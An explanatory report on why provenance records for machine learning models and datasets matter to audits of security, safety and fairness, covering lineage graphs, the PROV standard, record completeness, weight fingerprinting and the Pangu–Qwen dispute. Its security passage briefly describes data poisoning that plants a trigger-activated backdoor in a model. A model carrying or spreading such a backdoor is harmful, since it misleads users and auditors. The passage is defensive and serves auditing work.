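# Why provenance records for machine learning models and datasets matter for auditing security, safety and fairness

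## How models and datasets are made, and what an audit asks

A provenance record is a history of what went into a machine learning model or dataset, who built and handled it, when, and by what steps. The term is borrowed from the art trade, where a painting's provenance is the chain of its past owners. Engineers adopted it because banks, clinics and public bodies now rely on models, and the people who have to check those models often need to know what happened months earlier inside another organisation.

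A machine learning model is software that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. An artefact is anything that people produce or use in making a model, including weights, datasets, code, configuration files and test results.

### From raw text to a working product

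The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, points out that outsiders know little about how most of the leading models are made. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Its developers released the training data, code, intermediate versions and logs along with the models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, but the steps in making them are much the same.

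Making a model starts with data. The Olmo team gathered web pages, academic PDFs and other text, and cleaned it into a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained on a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool, with some of the better material repeated. Anyone who asks what the model learned from needs to know the mix, because the pool alone would mislead them. Some data also needs labels, which are the answers a model should learn, such as that an X-ray shows a fracture or that one reply to a customer is better than another. Data workers do much of the labeling by hand. Developers also use existing models to write, label or filter data, and *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) counts these models among the new model's ancestors.

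Developers train a base model on most of the data, then make other models from it. Training the larger Olmo 3 base model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. The team trained it first on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on long documents. For the second stage, they did two training runs in parallel and merged the resulting models.

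Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. Here it took about nine days, in three rounds. The model trained first on example answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which it received a reward for good answers, such as a mathematical result that a program could check. The team ran each round several times with different settings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a leading model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

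Developers evaluate the model throughout this process using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Olmo team used scores from small trial models to make decisions about the large ones. Once satisfied, a developer may publish the weights on a hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models and datasets, or keep them on its own servers and sell access.

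Deployment usually adds more parts. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an imagined bank that licenses a base model and fine-tunes it on old customer-service transcripts. The bank's engineers write standing instructions for the model, connect it to the current list of mortgage products, add filters for inappropriate content, and release the assistant to some customers.

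By that point a model may have a long lineage, the part of provenance that covers which artefacts it descends from. Hong and colleagues mapped the ancestry of the Olmo 3 family by hand and found 681 artefacts with 1,357 dependencies between them. In a separate reconstruction, *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) reports 409 ancestors for one member of the family, Olmo 3 Instruct, with chains up to eight steps long.

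### Who does the work

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework for making a model's history checkable, divides the process into four stages: data processing, training, evaluation and deployment. The steps above fit into these stages as follows.

| Step | Stage | Who usually does it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting, cleaning and labelling data | Data processing | Data collectors and data workers | Datasets, labels, filtering code |
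| Training a base model | Training | A model builder, often on rented machines | Weights, configuration, logs |
| Fine-tuning | Training | The same builder or a different company | New weights, smaller datasets |
| Evaluation | Evaluation | The builder, sometimes outside testers | Test results |
| Release | Between stages | The builder and a hub | Published files and their descriptions |
| Deployment | Deployment | The company offering the product | A running system and its logs |

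They also name six kinds of participant. Artefact producers create datasets and models. Machine-learning-as-a-service providers run the computers that producers use for training. Hubs store and distribute the results. A transparency service keeps the information that verifiers need to check an artefact. Verifiers include auditors, regulators and cautious customers. Model users put a model to work or build another one on top of it, and those who build one become producers too.

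The term "producer" covers several roles. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) distinguish three in *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance: the model owner, who has a task and sets the requirements; the builder, who designs and trains the model; and the data collector. One firm can fill all three roles. If the owner did not collect the data, it may have to answer for the model while knowing the data only from the collector's description.

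### How an audit differs from a test

An audit assesses, against stated criteria, an artefact and how it was made, using evidence others can check. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for examinations of the technology alone, and uses "assurance" when the examination also covers the process. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, include processes and whole organisations, and require independence. Only the broad sense works for provenance, because the narrow one excludes how the model was made.

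A benchmark test is narrower than an audit and scores a model on certain tasks under certain conditions. For example, Olmo 3.1 Think, the family's flagship, scores 96.2 on a mathematics benchmark called MATH. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would class this as evaluation, which measures a property. The paper distinguishes evaluation from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in a training run. An audit can involve both. An auditor would ask who ran the MATH test, with what settings, and whether the questions were in the training data.

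Details like these can decide the result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own checks of five safety benchmarks on two models. They found that implementation choices that don't show in the reported numbers could by themselves produce a conclusion. None of their results counted as confirmed under the six-point standard they then applied. They present this work as one small case study.

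Auditing practices are more firmly established in older industries such as aerospace. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that aerospace auditors are external and independent, follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and test at the level where the fault would occur. For example, they test the whole aircraft for faults that would occur at that level. The paper reviews 58 documents on auditing AI systems beyond the model alone and finds large gaps between them and these expectations. About two thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

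At the imagined bank, a customer follows the assistant's guidance months after launch, then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit their income. Investigators need to establish which version of the assistant answered that customer, under which instructions and settings, and who approved its release. Questioning the assistant now would only show them how it currently behaves.

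Who carries out the audit also matters. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call an audit internal when the model's owner conducts it and external when an independent party does. Internal auditors can read the code and logs, but Verma and colleagues report that the public and other outsiders do not regard internal audits' findings as credible. External auditors are independent but may only be able to send queries to the finished model. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have secure access to confidential material, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

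### Three qualities to audit

A quality attribute is a property that an audit assesses. This report covers security, safety and fairness, which overlap. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) put safety and security in a single category in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, and Brundage and colleagues list bias among the causes of safety accidents.

Security means protecting a model, its data and the surrounding systems from unauthorised access, theft, manipulation or disruption. Auditors who examine a model's history are largely concerned with manipulation. One form is poisoning, which means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A security auditor would ask whether anyone could have changed the data or the weights between collection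 and deployment without the developer noticing.

Safety means that the system works without causing significant harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a clinic where an assistant drafts visit notes and staff later notice delays in following up abnormal test results. An auditor would ask whether the training and evaluation data covered the kinds of patients and visits in which the delays occurred.

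Fairness is harder to pin down. Toreini and colleagues call a decision rule unfair if it treats people who are alike in the relevant respects differently because of a personal characteristic that should not count. Turning that into a measurement gives competing answers. Write A for a person's group, Y = 1 for a borrower who would repay, and Ŷ = 1 for a loan the model approves. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

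P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates among those who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, of whom 60 in one group and 30 in the other would repay, and the model approves exactly those 90 people. The model satisfies equality of opportunity but fails demographic parity, because the approval rates are 60% and 30%. An auditor therefore has to state which fairness criterion applies before judging the model. If the model fails, the auditor next asks, as Toreini and colleagues do, whether the bias was already in the raw data and whether any processing step affected it.

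### Hashes and signatures

Discussions of provenance records often refer to hashes, a tool from cryptography. A hash is a short value that a fixed procedure computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. For a file that contains only the word "hello", the result begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, it begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor who has the hash of a dataset from the day of training can check whether the current copy is the same. If the hashes differ, the auditor can't tell from them what changed or who changed it.

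A digital signature ties a file or statement to a secret key held by the signer, who publishes a matching public key. Suppose a data team signs the sentence "We removed duplicates from dataset 2cf24dba on 3 March." Anyone with the team's public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly those words. The check fails if somebody changes "March" to "May", but it can't show whether the team removed any duplicates.

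### The argument for provenance records

The case that auditors need these histories rests on four premises:

1. The security, safety and fairness of a model or dataset depend partly on how people made it.
2. The finished artefact does not reveal everything relevant about its making.
3. A provenance record can carry what is missing, if it is complete.
4. Auditors can trust the record.

The conclusion is that auditors need provenance records to judge whether a model is secure, safe and fair.

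In the third premise, a history is complete if it is missing no step that could change the answer to the audit question. The bank's investigators need every change to the assistant's instructions, but they probably don't need a list of the web pages used to train the base model. An auditor looking for poisoned data might need that list and not the changes to the instructions.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If testing a finished model could reveal everything that matters about how it was made, auditors would do better to spend their money on tests. If records are honest but have many gaps, the remedy is more thorough record-keeping. Untrustworthy records are a worse problem, because an auditor who relies on a false history may be more mistaken than one who has no history.

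"Need" is also a strong word. Under the third and fourth premises, a record can supply the information an audit requires, but something else might supply it too. An auditor might interview the engineers, or pay to repeat the training and compare the results. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that one pass through the whole process for the larger Olmo 3 takes about 56 days and costs about $2.75 million, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Repeating the training would also require knowing the data, the code and the settings, which make up most of a provenance record.

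## What a provenance record contains and when it is complete

Cheney points out in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (2010) that a digital file needs a provenance as much as a painting does, because people can alter or forge it without being detected. Buneman, Khanna and Tan had already observed in *Data Provenance* (2001) that people who copy or transform a database typically lose the information about where its contents came from.

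### Why-provenance and where-provenance

*Why and Where* (2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced the existence of a result, and where-provenance is the location in the source that a value came from.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference between why-provenance and where-provenance with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours, and the answer includes BayTours, 415-1200. BayTours offers boat tours in Santa Cruz and Monterey, so the why-provenance of this answer is two sets of rows: the agency's row with the Santa Cruz tour, and the agency's row with the Monterey tour. Either set is enough to put BayTours on the list. The where-provenance of the phone number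 is a single cell in the agency table.

If the phone number is wrong, where-provenance identifies the cell to correct. If BayTours has stopped running boat tours, why-provenance shows that both tours need to be removed. Because the name "BayTours" is in both tables, two queries can return identical results but copy the name from different tables. The record therefore has to include the query exactly as written.

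Where-provenance and why-provenance both apply well to data preparation, but less well to training. Training doesn't copy a model's weights from the data, so the weights have no where-provenance. Their why-provenance is nearly the whole training set, because any example may have affected any weight. Records of training therefore mostly describe steps and whole artefacts.

### The history as a graph

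The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) produced PROV, a general vocabulary for such histories. *PROV-DM* (2013) uses three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Standard relations connect these types, such as an activity that *used* an entity, an entity that *was derived from* another, or an agent that *acted on behalf of* another. A record can also include a plan, the steps someone intended to follow, which an auditor can compare with what they did.

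A provenance record can be drawn as a graph, with artefacts and operations as nodes and "derived from" links as edges. The graph can't contain a loop. De Nies (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, explains that a derived entity must be newer than the one it came from, so a loop would make an entity older than itself. Retraining a model on its own outputs doesn't create a loop, because the retrained model is a new entity with its own node.

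*Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets* (Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli, 2020) adapts the graph to machine learning and stores it on a blockchain. The nodes are datasets, models and operations, and the edges link parents to children. An operation and a dataset can together produce a new dataset or a model, and several models can produce one model. An operation is an algorithm, such as a filtering script, whereas an activity in PROV is an event. The difference matters to an auditor because a firm may have a filtering script that it has never run, or that it has run twice with different settings.

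### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital exports 10,000 discharge letters, and a contractor labels each one "urgent follow-up" or "routine". A software firm drops 400 of the letters, sets aside 1,000 for testing and uses the other 8,600 to fine-tune a publisher's base model. A clinic buys the fine-tuned model and sets the confidence score at which it alerts a nurse.

| Artefact | Direct parents | Step | Who did it |
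|---|---|---|---|
| Exported letters | Patient records | Export, removal of names | Hospital |
| Labelled letters | Exported letters, labelling instructions | Labelling | Contractor, on the hospital's behalf |
| Training set and test set | Labelled letters | Dropping 400 letters, splitting the rest | Firm |
| Base model | Publisher's text collection | Training | Publisher |
| Fine-tuned model | Base model, training set | Fine-tuning | Firm |
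| Clinic's assistant | Fine-tuned model, alert threshold | Deployment | Clinic |

In the graph, one path runs from the patient records through the exported letters, the labelled letters and the training set to the fine-tuned model. A shorter path runs from the publisher's text through the base model to the same fine-tuned model. A single edge leads from the fine-tuned model to the clinic's assistant. The test set branches off from the labelled letters.

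A backward query finds what went into an artefact. The auditor looks up the assistant's parents, then their parents, and continues until nothing has a recorded parent. This finds nine ancestors, including the labelling instructions, which a list of the firm's own files might well omit. The test set is not among them if the firm used it only for a final score. If the firm tried several settings and kept the model that scored best on the test letters, the test set influenced the result, and the record needs an edge for it too.

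A forward query finds what was derived from an artefact. Suppose the hospital discovers that its export attached some letters to the wrong patients. Following the edges the other way from the exported letters leads to the labelled letters, both parts of the split, the fine-tuned model and the assistant. All of these may have the fault, though the query can't show whether the fault did any harm. Forward queries are harder to answer in practice. The hospital knows who received its letters, but learns about the clinic only if the firm and the clinic add their own entries.

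Lüthi and colleagues modelled a similar real project at the Technical University of Munich. The project collected camera and sensor data in an operating theatre to develop models that support surgery. Staff anonymised the data, experts labelled it, and outside developers received the training and validation data but not the test data. The developers then returned their models to the hospital for evaluation.

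### How other documents differ

Several other kinds of documentation overlap with provenance records. In the hospital example, they would leave different gaps.

| Document | What an auditor learns | What it would usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or datasheet | What a model or dataset is for, and its known limits | Who dropped the 400 letters, and when |
| Bill of materials | Which datasets, models and software are in the product | How the firm altered and combined them |
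| Signature on a file | That the holder of a key approved exactly this file | What happened before the signing |
| Experiment-tracking log | The versions, settings and scores of training runs | Labelling and other work outside those runs |
| Watermark on AI outputs | That a certain model probably produced a text or image | How anyone made that model |

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as short, human-readable documents on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset. A model card can also include provenance, and the paper recommends that cards cover where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned it. But prose is hard to query. An auditor with 300 model cards who wants to know which models used the hospital's letters has to read all 300 and hope that the writers used the same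 name for the dataset.

In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) call checking a file's signature and hash "authentication", and use "provenance" for how people processed all the pieces that led to a prediction. If someone at the contractor deliberately mislabels letters and the contractor then signs the dataset, the file passes authentication, because the signature doesn't show how the labels were made.

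Experiment trackers, tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases that log training runs, come closest to a provenance record. According to Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, trackers handle dataset versions, model versions and training settings, but were not built to record preprocessing steps or the choice of input features. Trackers also usually run on top of the training software, so the log and the model can become separated, as Pocock (2021) warns in *Tribuo*. His library, Tribuo, writes the record itself and stores it inside the model, where it is hard to confuse with another model's record.

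### When a record is complete

Vonderhaar and colleagues list what a machine learning provenance record might contain. For data, the list includes the source, the collector and date, the rules for including or excluding items, each preprocessing step, the labels and who assigned them, and the split between training and test sets. For models, it includes the base model, the training settings, the code, the logs and the computing environment. Many of the data entries require a person and a date.

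A record can contain all of this and still be missing the one fact an auditor needs, which is why completeness depends on the audit question. Acar, Ahmed and colleagues (2013), in *A Core Calculus for Provenance*, give a precise version of this idea, which they call disclosure. Write t for a possible history, meaning everything that happened, P(t) for the record it leaves, and Q(t) for the true yes-or-no answer to the question. The record is complete for Q if, for every pair of possible histories t and t′:

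P(t) = P(t′) implies Q(t) = Q(t′)

A record is complete for a question if every history that could have left that record gives the same answer. Suppose the question is whether the firm removed letters about patients over 80, and the record contains only the 9,600 letters that remained. The 400 missing letters might have been blank scans, or they might all have been about patients over 80. The remaining letters would be the same in either case, so the record is incomplete for this question. It may still be complete for the question of whether the contractor labelled every letter used in training.

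Some records also settle a question only some of the time. Suppose a tool logs every deletion by a script but none that people make by hand. If the log shows a script removing the letters about older patients, the auditor knows they were deleted. If the log is empty, the auditor still doesn't know, because someone may have deleted them by hand. A missing entry is evidence that an event didn't happen only when the auditor knows that the tool would have recorded it. All of this assumes that the entries are true, as did most of the research Acar and colleagues reviewed.

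Vonderhaar and colleagues tested whether a small record was enough to reproduce a model. They trained a linear regression, a model that fits a straight line to data, and saved the training and test data, the preprocessing steps and the fitted line. They then followed the saved steps in Excel, removing empty rows, rescaling the input and fitting the line again, and got the same line. The record was therefore complete for checking whether the saved data and preprocessing steps produce the model. They add that a regression with several inputs might also need a record of how the developer chose them.

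Other researchers use "complete" more narrowly. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) reports 100% provenance completeness over 1,445 automated trials, meaning that every trial had an unbroken chain of identifiers from the proposal through the code change, the run and the score to the final decision. An auditor can use this chain to find the records for each trial, but the records may not contain enough information to answer a particular question. Similarly, the PROV rules for a valid record check that the history is consistent but allow placeholders for unknown steps, so a valid record can have missing steps.

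Some audit questions are about what would have happened under different conditions. If the clinic's assistant marked an urgent letter as routine, investigators may ask whether it would have done so if trained on correct labels. Cheney distinguishes records that reproduce the actual result from records that also predict the result for different inputs. A copy of the result is enough to reproduce it but doesn't explain it. To answer the question about labels, investigators would need the data, code and settings themselves, so that they could correct the labels and retrain the model.

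### Hard cases

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them, so a merged model has several parents in the graph. To show that the hospital's letters did not go into it, the record has to list every parent, and each parent needs a record that is complete for the same question. One documented path is enough to show that they did. In Tribuo, a model that combines the predictions of several others carries a full record for each of them.

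Distillation is harder because the small model learns from the large one's answers without inheriting any weights, so a record that tracks only weights would not link the two. Under PROV, a product derives from something used in an activity only if that thing influenced the product. A painting, for example, does not derive from paint that the artist mixed but never applied. The small model therefore derives from the large one, through the dataset of answers, only if the developer trained on at least some of them.

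Developers also use a large model only to grade examples, then train a small model on those with high grades. The grades affect the small model's training data, even though that data contains none of the large model's text. That seems like enough influence to require an edge in the provenance graph. However, W3C leaves the conditions for derivation open, so two honest record keepers could draw different graphs of the same work, and an auditor needs to know which rule each followed.

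For machine-generated data, Vonderhaar and colleagues would record the prompt and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in generating the text. The record should also include the exact version of the generating model, and the developer should keep the generated text because the model's owner may withdraw the model. When a developer makes new rows by copying old ones with small changes, software can often link each new row to its original, according to Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*. A letter that a language model writes from a prompt has no original row, so tracing whose personal data is behind it means examining both the prompt and the training history of another company's model.

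A provenance record can keep an entry for data that has been deleted. PROV's term for deletion is invalidation, which marks the point after which an entity no longer exists. Suppose the hospital deletes a patient's letter at the patient's request. If the record still lists the letter's identifier, an auditor can establish that the letter was in the training set, but nobody can still check whether its label was right. Keeping the identifier may also partly defeat the purpose of the deletion. The fine-tuned model still exists, so the forward query remains necessary.

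The most ordinary omission is an unrecorded decision to drop rows, and it may also be the easiest to miss. Software can catch part of this. Chapman, Lauro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance*, built a tool that compares a table before and after each step, so it can detect deletions without analysing the code that made them. They ran it on a standard preparation of the COMPAS data, which researchers use to predict whether a person will reoffend. One step deleted records with missing values, which cut the table from 7,214 records to 6,907, and the tool logged the deleted values as invalidated.

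Belhajjame and colleagues store the same information as a grid of zeros and ones. Each column is an input row, each row is an output row, and a 1 means that the output came from that input. If a firm drops the third of four letters, the grid is:

```
1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0
0 0 0 1
```

The third column contains only zeros, so the dropped letter is still visible in the record.

Neither method records a reason. The 307 missing COMPAS records are about 4% of the data, and an auditor would want to know whether missing values were more common in some groups of people than in others. The tool can help with that because the deleted rows remain identifiable, unless an analyst removed them in a spreadsheet before the tool started. In that case the record looks the same as if the rows had never existed, and only a person's note could make it complete. Vonderhaar and colleagues ask for such a note, with the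 exclusion rule, the person and the date.

### Whether any history can be complete

Arguably, no record of anything is ever complete. Cheney asks where recording everything about a computation would end. A record could include every function call, every instruction, every molecular interaction, or even what the programmer ate for breakfast. Saving only the program and its inputs does not avoid the problem, because the surrounding computer system also affects the result and changes over the years.

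The objection is much weaker against completeness for a particular question than against absolute completeness. The programmer's breakfast has no bearing on whether the hospital's letters were used to train the model, so a record can omit it, along with nearly everything else, and still answer that question.

But people write the record before they know the question. In the hospital example, the firm might record everything needed to reproduce its model and then be asked about the contractor's working conditions, because tired staff had mislabelled the night's last batch. A firm can't prepare for every such question, but it can decide in advance which questions its records should answer, and state which steps it monitored and which it did not. An auditor can then tell whether a missing entry suggests that nothing happened or only that nobody was monitoring that step.

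Low-level monitoring, which in some systems logs activity across a whole computer, gives the strongest grounds for claiming that nothing happened beyond what was recorded. *High-throughput Ingest of Provenance Records into Accumulo* (2016) describes such records as complete but lacking in context, and expensive to store. A log might show that a process read a file at 14:02 and wrote a shorter one at 14:03. The auditor would still have to work out that this was the firm dropping 400 letters, and would not know why it did so.

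### How much detail to keep

A dataset-level record is enough to establish whether the hospital's letters went into the model. Establishing whether one patient's letter did requires links between individual rows. Finding out whether the model was trained on that letter before or after a certain version was saved requires a record of the training steps. W3C leaves the level of detail to whoever applies the standard, and the resources needed differ enormously between levels.

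Chapman and colleagues measured the storage and time needed to track individual values, an even finer level of detail than rows. The records took up 20 MB for a table of 1,000 rows, 71 MB for the COMPAS data and 1.04 GB for a census table of 32,561 rows. Capturing them on a laptop took between 1.4 and 28 seconds. Most of the entries in the census record came from a single step that turned text columns into yes-or-no columns. This step added 90 columns, which created about 2.9 million new values to track.

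Row-level records need much less computing and storage than cell-level records. *You Say 'What', I Hear 'Where' and 'Why'* (2018), a study of tracing in database queries, found that moving from cells to rows cut the processing overhead by about a factor of ten. Belhajjame and colleagues keep row-level links and add a short note on which columns each step affected, which lets them work out much of the finer detail. A link between two rows can be as small as two eight-byte numbers, so one processing step over a billion documents would need 16 GB at that size, much less than the documents themselves.

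The storage system may also limit what a record can contain. In the one Lüthi and colleagues used, an artefact could have about 1,200 parents. That is enough when each parent is a whole dataset, but a training set of 8,600 individually tracked letters would need at least eight intermediate groups.

Training is the part of a provenance record that can take the most storage. A model with 32 billion weights, the size of the larger Olmo 3, takes up about 64 GB at two bytes per weight. Saving a copy after each of 100,000 training steps would take 6.4 petabytes. A developer can instead save occasional copies, along with the order of the examples and the random seeds, and recompute the steps between them if someone asks.

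The same method works for data preparation. The firm could keep its datasets, scripts and settings, and rerun the script only when someone asks which letter became which row. That saves a lot of storage, but it doesn't recover edits made by hand, and it needs the original letters. Rerunning is less dependable for training because, as Lüthi and colleagues note, many training algorithms do not produce exactly the same model twice. A firm that intends to delete its data would do better to save the links between letters and rows first.

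## What can be learned from a finished model without its records

If a publisher releases a model's weights, an outsider with a laptop can often work out which base model it came from, whatever the publisher wrote about it. The case for provenance records assumes that a finished model hides part of its history, which is less true of ancestry than it might seem.

This works because fine-tuning changes most of the weights very little, so a fine-tuned model's weights nearly match its parent's, position by position. Training a base model starts from random numbers, so the weights of two base models trained separately match no better than chance, even if the models have the same design.

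### Reading ancestry from the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a free tool that makes this comparison for models on Hugging Face, where naming a parent is optional and most publishers don't do it. The tool works in five steps:

1. It reads the header of the model file, which lists every matrix of weights with its size and position, and translates the publisher's names for the matrices into standard roles.
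2. For each large matrix, it hashes the role, the layer and a fixed number to get a random seed. The seed selects 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. Any two models of the same shape therefore yield samples from exactly the same positions.
3. It downloads only the parts of the file that it needs. For a model with 7 billion weights, this is 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB.
4. It compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models, using four measures of similarity.
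5. A statistical formula combines the four measures into a probability. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above, and calls anything between 0.50 and 0.90 suggestive but not conclusive.

The simplest of the four measures is cosine similarity. For two lists of sampled weights x and y, it is

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² · √Σ yᵢ²)

This measure is 1 if the lists are the same apart from scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The other measures compare how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, some short lists of weights that the tool reads in full, and the singular values of the matrices. Singular values describe how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs.

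Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose parents the publishers had documented, with 8 candidate parents. They excluded two models from the scoring because they expected the tool to abstain on them. It picked the right parent for all 13 others and reported no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for a wrong pairing was 0.66.

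That is a small test, as they acknowledge. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, which they aren't quite, zero errors would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.8%. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, so a rate of 1% could mean 29,000 false accusations. The benchmark also contains only models with openly documented parents, so it can't show how the tool performs when a publisher hides a model's parent.

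The tool can sometimes recover the recipe for a merged model too. Most merging methods come close to averaging the parents' weights, so a sample y from the merged model is roughly the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, with α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

The tool finds the proportions that fit best. The published recipe for Monarch-7B has proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But someone has to supply the list of possible parents. When the list for a descendant of Monarch-7B included the descendant's grandparents but not its actual parent, the tool assigned a proportion of 0.44 to one of the grandparents.

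*modelDNA* cannot detect distillation, because a student model need not share any weights with its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir say every method that uses only weights has this limitation. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so "no match" is not evidence that a developer started from scratch.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) puts this kind of comparison on a firmer statistical basis. The method starts by assuming that two models were trained from independent random starting weights. It then generates variants of each model that would have been equally likely under that assumption, and checks how often a variant resembles the other model as closely as the real one does. This gives the exact probability that so close a resemblance would arise by chance, whatever data the developers used. Among 21 open models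 (210 pairs), the tests identified every related pair. The probabilities are exact only under certain assumptions about the models' design and training.

In the hospital example, a tool like *modelDNA* could probably link the software firm's fine-tuned model to the publisher's base model, but it would reveal nothing about the discharge letters, the contractor who labelled them or the 400 letters the firm dropped.

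### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

In a paper posted on GitHub on 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI argued that Huawei had derived its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative blocks of weights and uses only some of them for each token. One way to build such a model, called upcycling, is to copy some of an ordinary model's blocks several times and continue training.

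Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, looked at the four kinds of matrix in a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates the words of a text to each other. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, layer by layer, which gives one curve per kind of matrix:

S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L), where σ_l is the standard deviation in layer l

They rescaled the curves and measured the correlation between those of the two models. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

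They also checked the method on known cases. The curves of a model that NVIDIA fine-tuned from Meta's Llama were almost identical to the original's. The curves of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling a smaller model, also stayed similar to the smaller model's. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) links the same two Alibaba models using a different weight-based method, so upcycling leaves evidence that others can find.

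The correlation of 0.927 is suspicious, but it is less of an outlier than it first appears, because correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 and each curve has only as many points as the model has layers. The method also gives no exact probability of a chance resemblance. A correlation cannot establish the misconduct and fabrication that Yoon and colleagues alleged in Huawei's technical report.

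Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying it had developed the model independently and had not started from another company's model (Reuters, 2025, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*). Huawei's published code also contained a leftover notice that assigned copyright to the Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost. Huawei replied that some of the code followed standard open-source practice and that it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notice is evidence about where the code came from, but a developer can reuse code without reusing any weights.

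HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the analysis during the dispute. Training records could have helped more than further correlations. If Huawei trained the model from scratch, it should have had the random starting weights, early saved versions and logs from its own processors. An independent auditor could have checked whether the early versions already resembled Qwen.

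### Comparing fingerprints with documented ancestry

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a useful test of provenance tools because the company documents their different parents, which include Qwen, Llama and NVIDIA's own base models. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined them with two tools. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares weights, while a tool from the company VAIL compares how models respond to fixed inputs. The researchers work for Cisco and VAIL, so they were testing their own companies' products.

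Each Nemotron model was compared with a catalogue of models, and the Qwen models among its closest matches were counted. Cisco's tool used the 15 closest of 184 models, and VAIL's used the 100 closest of 1,159.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share, Cisco's tool | Qwen share, VAIL's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
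| *Qwen share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both tools put the three groups in the expected order, but the averages are much less useful for judging a single model. With Cisco's tool, individual shares ranged from 7% to 33% in both the Qwen-based and NVIDIA-based groups. With VAIL's, at least one model with a documented Qwen parent had no Qwen models among its 100 closest neighbours.

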